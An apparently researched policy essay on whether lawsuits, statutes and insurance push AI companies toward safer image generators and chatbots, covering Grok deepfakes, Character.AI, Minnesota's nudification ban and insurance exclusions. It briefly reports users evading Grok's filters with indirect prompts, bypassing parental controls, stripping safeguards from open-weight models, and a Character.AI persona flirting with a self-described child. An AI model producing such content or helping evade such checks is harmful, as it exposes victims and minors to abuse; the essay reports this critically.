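Stability AI loosened a safeguard with no lawsuit or regulator involved. About two weeks after Stable Diffusion 2, the filtered model that had angered some users, the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It said the first filter had removed too many harmless pictures of people.

Annika Martin, the lawyer for the minors suing Stability AI, attributes the weaker safeguards in its later models to profit. The company gives a more innocent explanation. Both could be true, because a filter that removes ordinary photos of people will disappoint customers who have no interest in pornography.

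Developers of downloadable models face unusually strong pressure of this kind. OpenAI can withdraw the old version of ChatGPT when it adds a safeguard, but Stability AI couldn't withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 from people who already had it. Version 2 therefore had to compete with a free, less restricted model.

xAI had similar incentives. Musk praised X's growth in users while Grok was undressing people, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Lost customers are part of the cost of a safeguard, so the threat of lawsuits, fines or bans has to be larger to outweigh it.

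In May 2026 SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The lawsuits had therefore become a measurable cost, but the figure doesn't show how much of it xAI could avoid by improving Grok, since most of the pictures in the lawsuits already existed.

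### Did the new safeguards work?

The paywall seems to have quickly reduced the number of explicit deepfakes from Grok. On 9 January, reporters saw noticeably fewer than a few days earlier, according to a wire report carried by LexisNexis (2026). One would expect a drop when most users lose access to a tool, whether or not the tool itself becomes safer.

Later checks found that determined users could still make the pictures. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's website, some photorealistic. They showed celebrities, St. Clair and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the pictures disappeared after WIRED asked about them. InternetUA reports that users got past the filters by describing a scene indirectly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to doing this were circulating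 publicly.

WIRED's check doesn't measure how often Grok refuses requests for fake nudes. If, hypothetically, users made 100,000 such requests a day and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 100 would still succeed, and a reporter could soon find dozens of pictures. But xAI left the pictures WIRED found on its own website until a journalist pointed them out, which is a failure of moderation whatever the refusal rate.

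Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar view that month. In preliminary findings, the commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in protection from the start, and saw no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

In July, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused NPR's bikini prompt, while the free version of Grok showed an error when loading images, according to Michigan Public. A filter may have blocked Grok's picture, or something may have broken. The refusals suggest that a curious teenager could no longer get the picture from Google or OpenAI just by asking. But the prompt was very blunt, so the test provides little evidence about whether users who had read a guide to avoiding the filters could still get it.

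Character.AI's safeguards depend on knowing which users are children. Its separate model for teenagers couldn't protect a child whom the software treated as an adult. In October 2025, almost a year after the company introduced that model, an adult reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a chatbot based on Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it continued to flirt with her. The company took the character down.

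Ending open-ended chat has the same weakness. By March 2025, more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21.6 million US accounts belonged to people who gave an age under 18. The states think many other minors claimed to be adults. They also say that minors can get around the limit and that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories. In *Character.AI*, Common Sense Media advises against anyone under 18 using the platform, despite its guardrails.

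Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the limit a "good first step" but told Nolan that the features that make people emotionally dependent on the characters remained in place for adults. She also said that suddenly losing a chatbot could harm a teenager who had become attached to it.

ChatGPT's parental controls were also easy to avoid at first. In October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them within minutes by logging out and opening another account. OpenAI had acknowledged that its protections could be bypassed. The controls work only if the teenager accepts the parent's invitation, and the teenager can later unlink the accounts, although OpenAI then tells the parent.

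### Companies that nobody had sued

One way to look for the effect of lawsuits is to compare other companies. Google and OpenAI had tightened their image tools by July 2026, though nobody appears to have brought a major lawsuit against either over bikini pictures. Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters reported that its guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples in the guidelines were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

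All of these companies could have been responding to bad publicity and regulators rather than to the lawsuits, and Character.AI and OpenAI might have added their safeguards anyway. Companies also watch what happens to their competitors. Google's lawyers, for example, could read the complaints against xAI and advise the company to block the same requests. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, told KQED that other AI companies would take notice if the plaintiffs forced xAI to change.

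The effect of lawsuits on safeguards is hard to measure. If a lawsuit against xAI also makes Google more careful, comparing the two companies will understate the lawsuit's effect. If both companies are responding to Ofcom, a study that looks only at xAI will overstate it. Companies also usually change their products across the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare teenagers in states with strict liability rules with teenagers elsewhere.

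Internal documents would help more than another comparison of dates in establishing whether lawsuits changed safeguards. If they showed that OpenAI staff had proposed alerts for parents in June 2025 and a manager had rejected them until the Raines sued, that would be strong evidence that the lawsuit mattered. The lawsuit would deserve much less credit if OpenAI had already scheduled the alerts for September. Character.AI's settlement ended Garcia's case before a trial could make such documents public.

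### Liability and safety in other industries

Other industries give researchers more to work with, because states have changed their liability rules at different times. The results don't all favour lawsuits.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), studied state laws that made it harder to sue or limited what plaintiffs could win. They compared rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle accidents, as states adopted these laws between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the laws led to 24,000 fewer deaths overall. If liability makes companies more careful, weakening it should have increased deaths.

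They suggest two explanations. Lower legal costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so more people buy them. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation after an accident. The effect varied with the type of law. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer deaths, but laws that reduced an award when the victim had already received money from another source, such as insurance, were associated with more.

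Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found the opposite in hospitals. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), they studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. They counted adverse events that good care can often prevent and compared the trend to that in states that didn't introduce caps. Patient safety gradually got worse after the caps took effect, as the simple model of deterrence predicts when hospitals have less to lose from a mistake.

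Galasso and Luo's finding that new medical devices were safer during and after major litigation points the same way.

The hospital study is probably a better guide to lawsuits over fake nudes than the study of accidental deaths. A person who buys a ladder can use it carefully, but a surgical patient can do almost nothing to prevent a surgeon's mistake. A woman can likewise do little to prevent someone from making a fake nude of her, short of removing every photo of herself from the internet. Higher legal costs are also less likely to endanger her, because an image generator doesn't protect people as a medicine or a smoke alarm does. Her losses are mostly humiliation and distress, and the five states had capped compensation for that kind of harm.

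The comparison is weaker for chatbots. If the threat of lawsuits made a company withdraw a chatbot that helped some distressed users and harmed others, the users it helped could be worse off, as in Rubin and Shepherd's explanation about safety equipment. Hospitals also face malpractice claims regularly and have had decades to learn which precautions reduce them. OpenAI has no jury verdicts on chatbots to go by, so it has to guess which safeguards would protect it from liability.

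## Are statutes faster or better?

A legislature can spare companies that guesswork by writing down what their tools must not do. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed several laws about fake nudes since 2025, but slowly. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect 17 months after it was introduced, and a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later. The Amsterdam court took only five weeks to order xAI to stop making fake nudes of Dutch residents.

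Once a law is in force, though, it applies as soon as the harm begins, while a lawsuit can only come afterward. California's law against nudify services took effect on 1 January 2026, while Grok was editing photos of strangers on X to undress them.

| Measure | Introduced | Passed | In effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024, again in January 2025 | May 2025 | Crime in May 2025, removal duty in May 2026 | Users who publish images; platforms |
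| California's AB 621 | February 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | Nudify services, their suppliers, users who share images |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | February 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026, on hold since October | Toolmakers and their advertisers |
| US DEFIANCE Act | January 2024, again in May 2025 | Senate only, in July 2024 and January 2026 | Not law | Mainly users |
| British offence of making or supplying nudification tools | Promised in December 2025 | Spring 2026 | When ministers set a date | Toolmakers |
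| EU ban under the AI Act | Added to a November 2025 proposal | Agreed in May 2026 | December 2026 | Toolmakers and organisations using the tools |

### Laws for users, platforms and toolmakers

The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours, according to a government notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what victims can do if a platform misses the deadline.

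The removal duty covers services that mainly carry content from their users. A nudify website that makes a picture and sends it to one customer has nothing to take down. The act also gives victims no right to sue.

California already let victims sue people who shared fake sexual images of them. AB 621 also lets them sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids such conduct. A company that hosts a nudify service or processes its payments has 30 days to cut the service off after receiving evidence of what it does. After that, the law presumes that the company is helping knowingly. City attorneys can sue too. David Chiu supported the bill, which addresses a weakness in his case against the nudify websites, where registrars could refuse to help. But the 30-day rule applies to services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes, so it does little about Grok.

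The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share fake sexual images of them, for $150,000 or more. The Senate has passed it twice without objection, the second time during the outcry over Grok, but the House does not appear to have voted on it. Even if it becomes law, many of the defendants will be teenagers with no money to pay damages.

A law can also take months to come into force after it passes. In June 2025 the British Parliament made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone or to ask for one. Ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after Grok had produced millions of sexualised images. By then the government had promised a separate offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which it put in the Crime and Policing Bill. That bill appears to have become law in spring 2026.

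The EU's new ban is the broadest of these measures. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to add it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. It forbids tools built to make CSAM or intimate images of real people without consent, as well as tools that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second category includes general models like Grok. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies will have to guess what counts as "reasonable", much as they do under negligence law, but a regulator will judge their measures instead of a jury.

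### What Minnesota banned

Minnesota's law is stricter because it contains no such word. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The law also bans advertising these tools.

Nudifying a picture means altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part was that person's. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) explains that lawmakers exempted software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human. Someone who paints a fake nude by hand in an ordinary photo editor is therefore not using a banned tool.

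Under Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, the person in the picture can sue for damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. The company is liable even if it didn't know what the user was doing. The victim avoids most of the difficulties of a product liability case because she doesn't have to prove that the tool is a product, that a safer design existed or that she suffered physical harm.

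Three women told legislators in February 2026 that a man they trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One had missed two months of work and gone into debt while she helped identify the other victims. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it.

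### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories, so xAI seems to have joined the toolmakers that avoid asking a court whether Section 230 protects them.

xAI's main argument is *overbreadth*. A company normally has to show that a law is unconstitutional when officials apply it to that company. In a free speech case, it can instead ask the court to strike down the law entirely, by showing that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones.

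xAI objects that the law makes no exception for consent, so Grok could break it by altering a picture of the user who asked. Masnick and Moody point out in *Nudification stories* that the law's list of intimate parts, which comes from Minnesota's code on sexual crimes, includes the inner thigh. They cite Kathryn Tewson, a critic of both Musk and AI tools, who thinks Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. xAI also objects that the law covers pictures nobody shares, has no exemption for art, medicine or politics, and doesn't protect companies that police misuse.

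One of xAI's examples is weaker. The company says the law could cover its picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). But if the joke is obvious, a reasonable person wouldn't believe the bodies were really theirs, and the law wouldn't apply.

xAI also calculated that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion. That assumes the maximum penalty for every image, but even a tenth of it would be enough to make a company block many lawful edits.

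Minnesota replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. It quotes a ruling that compared selling tools for breaking copyright protection to selling lock picks to bookshop burglars, which has nothing to do with the ideas in the books. The state also argues that xAI can't assert its users' right to make these pictures, because xAI's own rules forbid them to nudify real people.

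The argument about users is clever, but the lock-pick comparison has a problem because a judge can tell whether Grok has broken the law only by looking at what its picture shows. If the court therefore applies strict scrutiny, the law's lack of an exception for consent will be hard to defend. The state's earlier law on private sexual images survived that test, but it applied only when the person had not consented.

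Much may depend on how many of the pictures covered by the law are harmless. Minnesota cites research that about 95% of deepfakes are sexually explicit and nonconsensual, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. But we can't use that figure to work out how many people use Grok to see themselves in swimwear, because they mostly keep the results private. xAI could probably estimate that number from its records.

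At a hearing on 19 August, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, suggested that Minnesota could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution, and perhaps by protecting companies that act in good faith. An exception for consent would take very little protection away from victims, but requiring distribution would take away a lot, because nudify services usually leave the sharing to their customers. Protecting companies that act in good faith would reopen the argument about which safeguards are good enough.

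The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), it turned against the final law after xAI sued, saying the legislature had failed to balance free speech against the needs of victims.

### The Justice Department's support

The US Justice Department filed a statement the day before the hearing. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but it agreed with much of xAI's criticism. Federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and allows pictures of adults who consent. The department gave the example of an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota might punish but federal law would not.

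The department also argued that federal law already addresses the same conduct. This is only partly true, because the Take It Down Act doesn't apply to a company whose tool makes an image for a private customer. More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, according to testimony that Minnesota cites, so a law against users often leaves victims with nobody to pursue.

### Two refusals and an appeal

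Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. On 31 July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) denied a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. Frank had asked the two sides to agree on a truce until he could hold a hearing on the normal schedule, but they could not.

On 4 September Frank denied a preliminary injunction. xAI had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not fix, and Frank took the delay as a sign that it would not. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He left the First Amendment question for later and called the constitutional issues "complex",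 as MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

Masnick argues that Frank made far too much of the delay, because three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional challenge. In one of the cases Frank relied on, the plaintiff had waited 16 months. Minnesota can fairly reply that its governor signed a ban on prediction markets almost three weeks after the nudification ban, with the same effective date, and three sets of plaintiffs had sued over it by 3 June, early enough for a judge to rule before August. xAI could have sued that early too. But its delay is little evidence of how much lawful speech it would have to block to avoid the penalties.

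The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, sided with xAI on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*). This was somewhat surprising, because in February the same court had declined to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*). The judges may have thought the nudification ban was probably unconstitutional, or may have wanted to spare xAI the penalties while they decided.

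The order puts the law on hold for now, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but the hold may be only partial. In Frank's court, xAI had asked only to block enforcement against itself, so Ellison might still be able to pursue a small nudify service. Because xAI sued only the attorney general, the order also may not stop a victim from bringing her own suit.

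Ellison does not appear to have sought a penalty from anyone in the nine weeks before the order.

### A different Grok for Minnesota

The law seems to have changed Grok anyway. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added state-specific restrictions. xAI also reported moderating over 10% more of the image-editing requests from Minnesota.

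This is better evidence of cause than we have for most changes to chatbots and image tools, because xAI named the law as its reason and changed Grok only where the law applied. But xAI was asking the court for relief and wanted to show that the law was harming it. The rise of at least 10% in blocked requests from Minnesota is also hard to interpret, because the extra requests could be for fake nudes, holiday photos or a mixture.

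The change is also awkward for xAI because it suggests that January's restrictions had left a gap, at least in Grok's separate image tool. Otherwise, there would have been nothing left to disable in Minnesota in August. xAI might answer that it only blocked lawful edits that Minnesota's broad definition covers.

Restricting users in Minnesota also does little for victims there, because people in other states can still upload the victims' photos. xAI does not appear to have said whether it kept the restrictions after the appeals court's order.

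### How lawsuits and statutes help each other

Lawsuits helped produce the Minnesota statute. RAINN, an anti-violence group, gave legislators a handout stating, as San Francisco's complaint had, that 16 nudify websites had received 200 million visits in six months. When xAI challenged the law, Minnesota's lawyers cited the minors' class action over Grok, two suits by families in Arkansas and Jess Asato's case in London as evidence of the harm. They also cited Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* in arguing that an AI tool is a product rather than speech.

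The statute could in turn help plaintiffs. If xAI tells a California jury that it could not have made Grok stricter, the plaintiffs can point out that it did so in Minnesota.

Statutes also depend on lawsuits for enforcement. To collect $500,000 from xAI, Ellison has to prove a violation in court, and a victim who wants damages has to do the same. The statute makes these cases easier to win, but it doesn't help anyone find an anonymous operator abroad or make that operator pay.

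### Rewriting product liability

A legislature can also leave the safeguards to companies and change the rules for suing them. The EU has done this with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, more than four years before it applies.

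The directive imposes strict liability. Plaintiffs generally get much less access to a company's documents in European courts than through American discovery, so the directive lets judges order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the plaintiff has shown that her account is likely.

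This should help the family of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, but it will help fewer victims of fake nudes. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and a violation of privacy isn't enough by itself. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her might have a claim if a doctor diagnoses her with depression, but might not if she is humiliated and frightened without a diagnosis. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. This would probably protect a hobbyist who publishes an image model, but a company such as Stability AI would find it harder to qualify.

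In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would make AI systems products under federal law. For AI, that would end the disagreement about software between judges such as Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers. Victims, states and the US attorney general could sue. The bill counts emotional distress and damage to reputation as harm, so it would suit victims of fake nudes better than the European directive does. It would also require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to accept court papers. A Chinese company with American customers might comply, but the owner of an illegal nudify website probably wouldn't. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on the bill.

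### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government may also try to block state statutes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws. In April the department backed xAI in another lawsuit, this one against Colorado's AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026).

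The department's filing in Minnesota cited the same policy and warned against "50 discordant state" standards. But an executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress has to override the law, or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Trump's order also said the national law he wanted should not displace state protections for children. Minnesota's ban covers adults as well as children, so a national law with that exception might still override the ban's protections for adults.

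Ordinary tort claims would be harder to remove through federal limits on state AI laws. The House's 2025 proposal made an exception for general laws that treat AI like anything else, so a negligence claim would probably have survived it, while a ban written specifically for nudification tools might not have. Congress can still override tort law, and the Supreme Court has found that it did so for some medical devices.

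San Francisco's suit against the nudify websites is a fairer comparison with Minnesota's ban than the suits over Grok, because the city and the state were both trying to stop tools that digitally undress people. The suit had visible results sooner and did not interfere with harmless edits. But the city had to pursue its defendants one at a time, while Minnesota covered the whole industry with one law. A narrower ban, with an exception for consent, would still cover most of the industry and be much easier to defend in court.

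| | San Francisco's suit | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 of 22 websites appeared inaccessible after about seven months; first injunction after nine and a half | 17 months from introduction to taking effect; xAI reported changes to Grok within weeks |
| Reach | Only the owners the city sued, and hard to enforce against those abroad | Every toolmaker and advertiser in theory, but officials and victims still have to find and sue them |
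| Precision | High: targets services whose purpose is undressing people | Low: also covers consenting adults, swimwear and pictures nobody shares |
| Durability | Briver's injunction is permanent; other owners can reopen under new names | On hold after two months, at least for xAI; if it survives, it lasts until lawmakers repeal it or Congress overrides it |

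## What lawsuits leave unaddressed

Neither Minnesota's ban nor San Francisco's suit would do much for a woman whose ex-boyfriend makes fake nudes of her at home, with a free model on his own computer. Legislatures would find that problem as hard as courts do, but they could more easily fix some other weaknesses of lawsuits, such as their cost and the secrecy of settlements.

### Models that nobody can recall

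Stability AI can't recall the models people have downloaded, because it published their *weights*, the numbers that determine what a model produces. Anyone with a copy of such an *open-weight* model can remove its safeguards.

Users can also add abilities that the developer left out. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular individuals. The common method, *low-rank adaptation*, trains a small add-on file without changing the original model. It needs as few as 20 pictures and takes 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and the targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Not every download led to a fake nude, but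 there were signs that many of the variants were meant for this.

A victim can sue the person who trained the add-on, if she can find him. The developer of the original model may never have had her photos, and some tools have no company behind them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes face-swapping programs that independent developers publish on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One of them, FaceSwap, has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier to making it.

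Product liability may not help the victim either, because it covers only commercial sales and distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly excludes a developer who releases a model without a commercial motive, though negligence law would still apply. She would then have to prove which model made the picture.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement that plaintiffs identify whose product injured them. DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, injured some of their daughters years later. Many of the daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so in 1980 California's supreme court let them recover from several manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. This approach would be hard to apply to image models. The pills were essentially identical, whereas some models make fake nudes much more readily than others, and nobody has reliable market shares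 for files that people copy for free.

The best remedy is to act before a model is released. A legislature could require developers to remove sexual images from the training data and to let outsiders test whether the model can still make fake nudes. Since users could restore that ability with add-ons, websites would also have to remove the add-ons that restore it. One site, Civitai, hosted most of the variants Hawkins found. These rules would make new models harder to misuse, but they would not remove older models from people's computers.

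### Victims who never sue

In American courts, each side generally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. A lawyer who takes a third of a $50,000 award earns less than $17,000, which may not cover the fee of an expert to test the image model. Good experts may also be hard to hire. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts outside the leading AI companies used to work for them and may still have a financial stake in them, while independent testers depend on the companies for access to the models.

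A legislature can make more of these cases affordable. Under Masha's Law, which the minors suing over Grok are using, a victim of child sexual exploitation who wins is entitled to at least $150,000 plus lawyers' fees. Few adults have a comparable claim against the maker of an AI tool.

Judges could also reduce the need for experts. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model does something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury should be allowed to infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. One version of his rule covers behaviour that violates other people's clear expectations of safety. This would probably include a mainstream photo tool that undresses a child in an image.

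Some victims can afford to sue but are afraid to. A pseudonym hides a woman's name from the public, but the company's lawyers can still question her about her private life. If she claims damages for distress, they may also ask for her therapy records. A city or state can sue without involving her, as San Francisco did, but the penalties then go to the government.

A compensation fund would avoid both problems. Since 2018, federal law has let some victims of traded CSAM take a fixed payment from a fund instead of proving their losses. A legislature could create a similar fund for victims of fake nudes and charge toolmakers for it, but would have to decide how much evidence to require from each victim.

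A fund can't help someone who doesn't know the picture exists. The police sometimes find out before the victim does, but the reports technology companies send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children often lack "sufficient or actionable information". The center wrote in March that the law did not require companies to include such information, according to Michigan Public. Congress could require every report to include the picture and the user's internet address. That would help the police identify more children, but only when the company runs the tool and notices the abuse. If a man makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it to himself, she will probably never find out, whatever the law requires.

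### Losses too small or too general for a case

AT&T advertised a free phone and then billed a California couple $30 for the sales tax. The couple wanted to bring a class action, but their contract required individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. In 2011 the US Supreme Court enforced the contract, even though hardly anyone would go to arbitration over $30.

An AI company could benefit in the same way. Suppose a million parents each pay $20 for a chatbot safety feature that doesn't work. Together they lose $20 million, but if the terms of service rule out class actions, no parent has much reason to bring a claim over $20. Congress could ban such terms in consumer contracts. Like X's forum clause, these terms don't bind attorneys general or victims who never agreed to them.

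Other losses are hard to turn into a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of AI interfering in an election, which may harm millions of voters without injuring any of them in a way that tort law recognises. A teenager who deletes all her photos because she fears nudify apps has also lost something, even if no one has used such an app on her. Legislatures can deal with such harms more easily because they can write a rule without an injured plaintiff.

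Liability also gives companies too little reason to pay for research that would help everyone. If one company discovers how to make models reliably refuse dangerous requests, its competitors can use the discovery too. A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that lawsuits alone can't solve this problem. Public funding for safety research could help solve it.

### What settlements hide

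A company may pay more to settle a lawsuit if its documents stay secret, and a victim may also want privacy. The next victim then has to gather the evidence again. Megan Garcia's settlement, for example, left other plaintiffs without a public account of what Character.AI and Google had known.

Some states restrict secrecy in settlements. A 1990 Florida law bars courts from concealing information about a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A complete ban on confidentiality could hurt victims, because companies might offer them less or refuse to settle. A better rule would let the parties keep names and payments private but not evidence of a continuing danger, although settlements under that rule would still not create a precedent.

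It would be better still if the public didn't have to wait for a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* proposes that frontier developers document their safety measures from the start, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. California took a step in this direction in 2025 with S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law limits penalties and, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

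Companies might still avoid looking for problems they would have to report. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone after failing to hire independent investigators. Its directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. This would give managers a reason to want the investigations done.

### Damages the company cannot pay

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in 2024, warns that what a company owns limits the threat of liability. A large AI accident could lead to lawsuits in many states under different rules, and those lawsuits together could bankrupt the developer. The report's key findings, which the blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reprints, add that some developers may ignore serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. RAND suggests that legislation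 could set minimum safety requirements for the most dangerous kinds of development.

Companies can also run out of money without a catastrophe. If 100 families each had a valid claim for $1 million against Character.AI, the $32 million bid for its platform would cover about a third of what they were owed, even if the company had no other creditors.

A company facing bankruptcy may also become more reckless. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $8 billion for an accident. It will fail if it does nothing, but if it rushes out a new model, it has a 30% chance of earning $6 billion and surviving. The owners have little to lose if the new model causes another disaster, because they were about to lose everything anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that an AI company in financial trouble would race even faster.

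#### Insurers are backing away

Liability insurance normally helps pay claims that would otherwise go unpaid, but insurers are trying to exclude AI from their coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for these exclusions by April 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions that year. Insurers may not use an approved exclusion, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to. But interest is growing in three standard exclusions that insurers can add to their policies, and a lawyer described "a major shift" in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

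The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a photo company could lose coverage for a claim merely because the plaintiff accused it of using AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what such exclusions cover.

The largest developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI was reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks in 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement that year was five times as large, and CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds.

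AI losses may be harder to insure than house fires, which usually happen independently, because a defect in a popular AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers also can't easily check how a company uses AI or whether its safeguards work.

The exclusions may matter most for small companies that build apps on someone else's model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the maker of a photo app paid OpenAI $6,000 in a year and then owed a victim $500,000, the company could generally recover no more than $6,000 from OpenAI. The victim isn't bound by that contract and could sue OpenAI herself, but she would have to prove a separate case.

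#### Making insurance compulsory

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Massachusetts did this for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. An insurer would examine the tool, set a premium based on the risk and pay victims up to the policy's limit.

Insurance premiums can make a safeguard worthwhile even for a company with little to lose. Suppose a company has $5 million, and each year there is a 10% chance that its tool will cause $20 million of harm. A $500,000 filter would reduce the chance to 2%. Without insurance, the company can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. If it buys the filter, it spends $500,000 and still has an expected loss of about $90,000, so it is better off not buying it. Now suppose the law requires $20 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay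 out. The annual premium is $2 million without the filter and $400,000 with it, so buying the filter saves the company $1.1 million after the cost of the filter.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the filter is effective. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose research CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and often reimbursed ransom payments to hackers. CSIS still thinks insurance could make AI safer, but only if independent organisations check companies' safeguards and the government collects data on accidents.

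A legislature also can't force insurers to offer policies they consider too risky, unless it is prepared to take on some of the risk. If no insurer will cover a tool, requiring insurance amounts to banning the tool. Specialist insurers already sell policies of up to $25 million or $50 million, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) forecasts that cover for AI agents and cybersecurity will grow.

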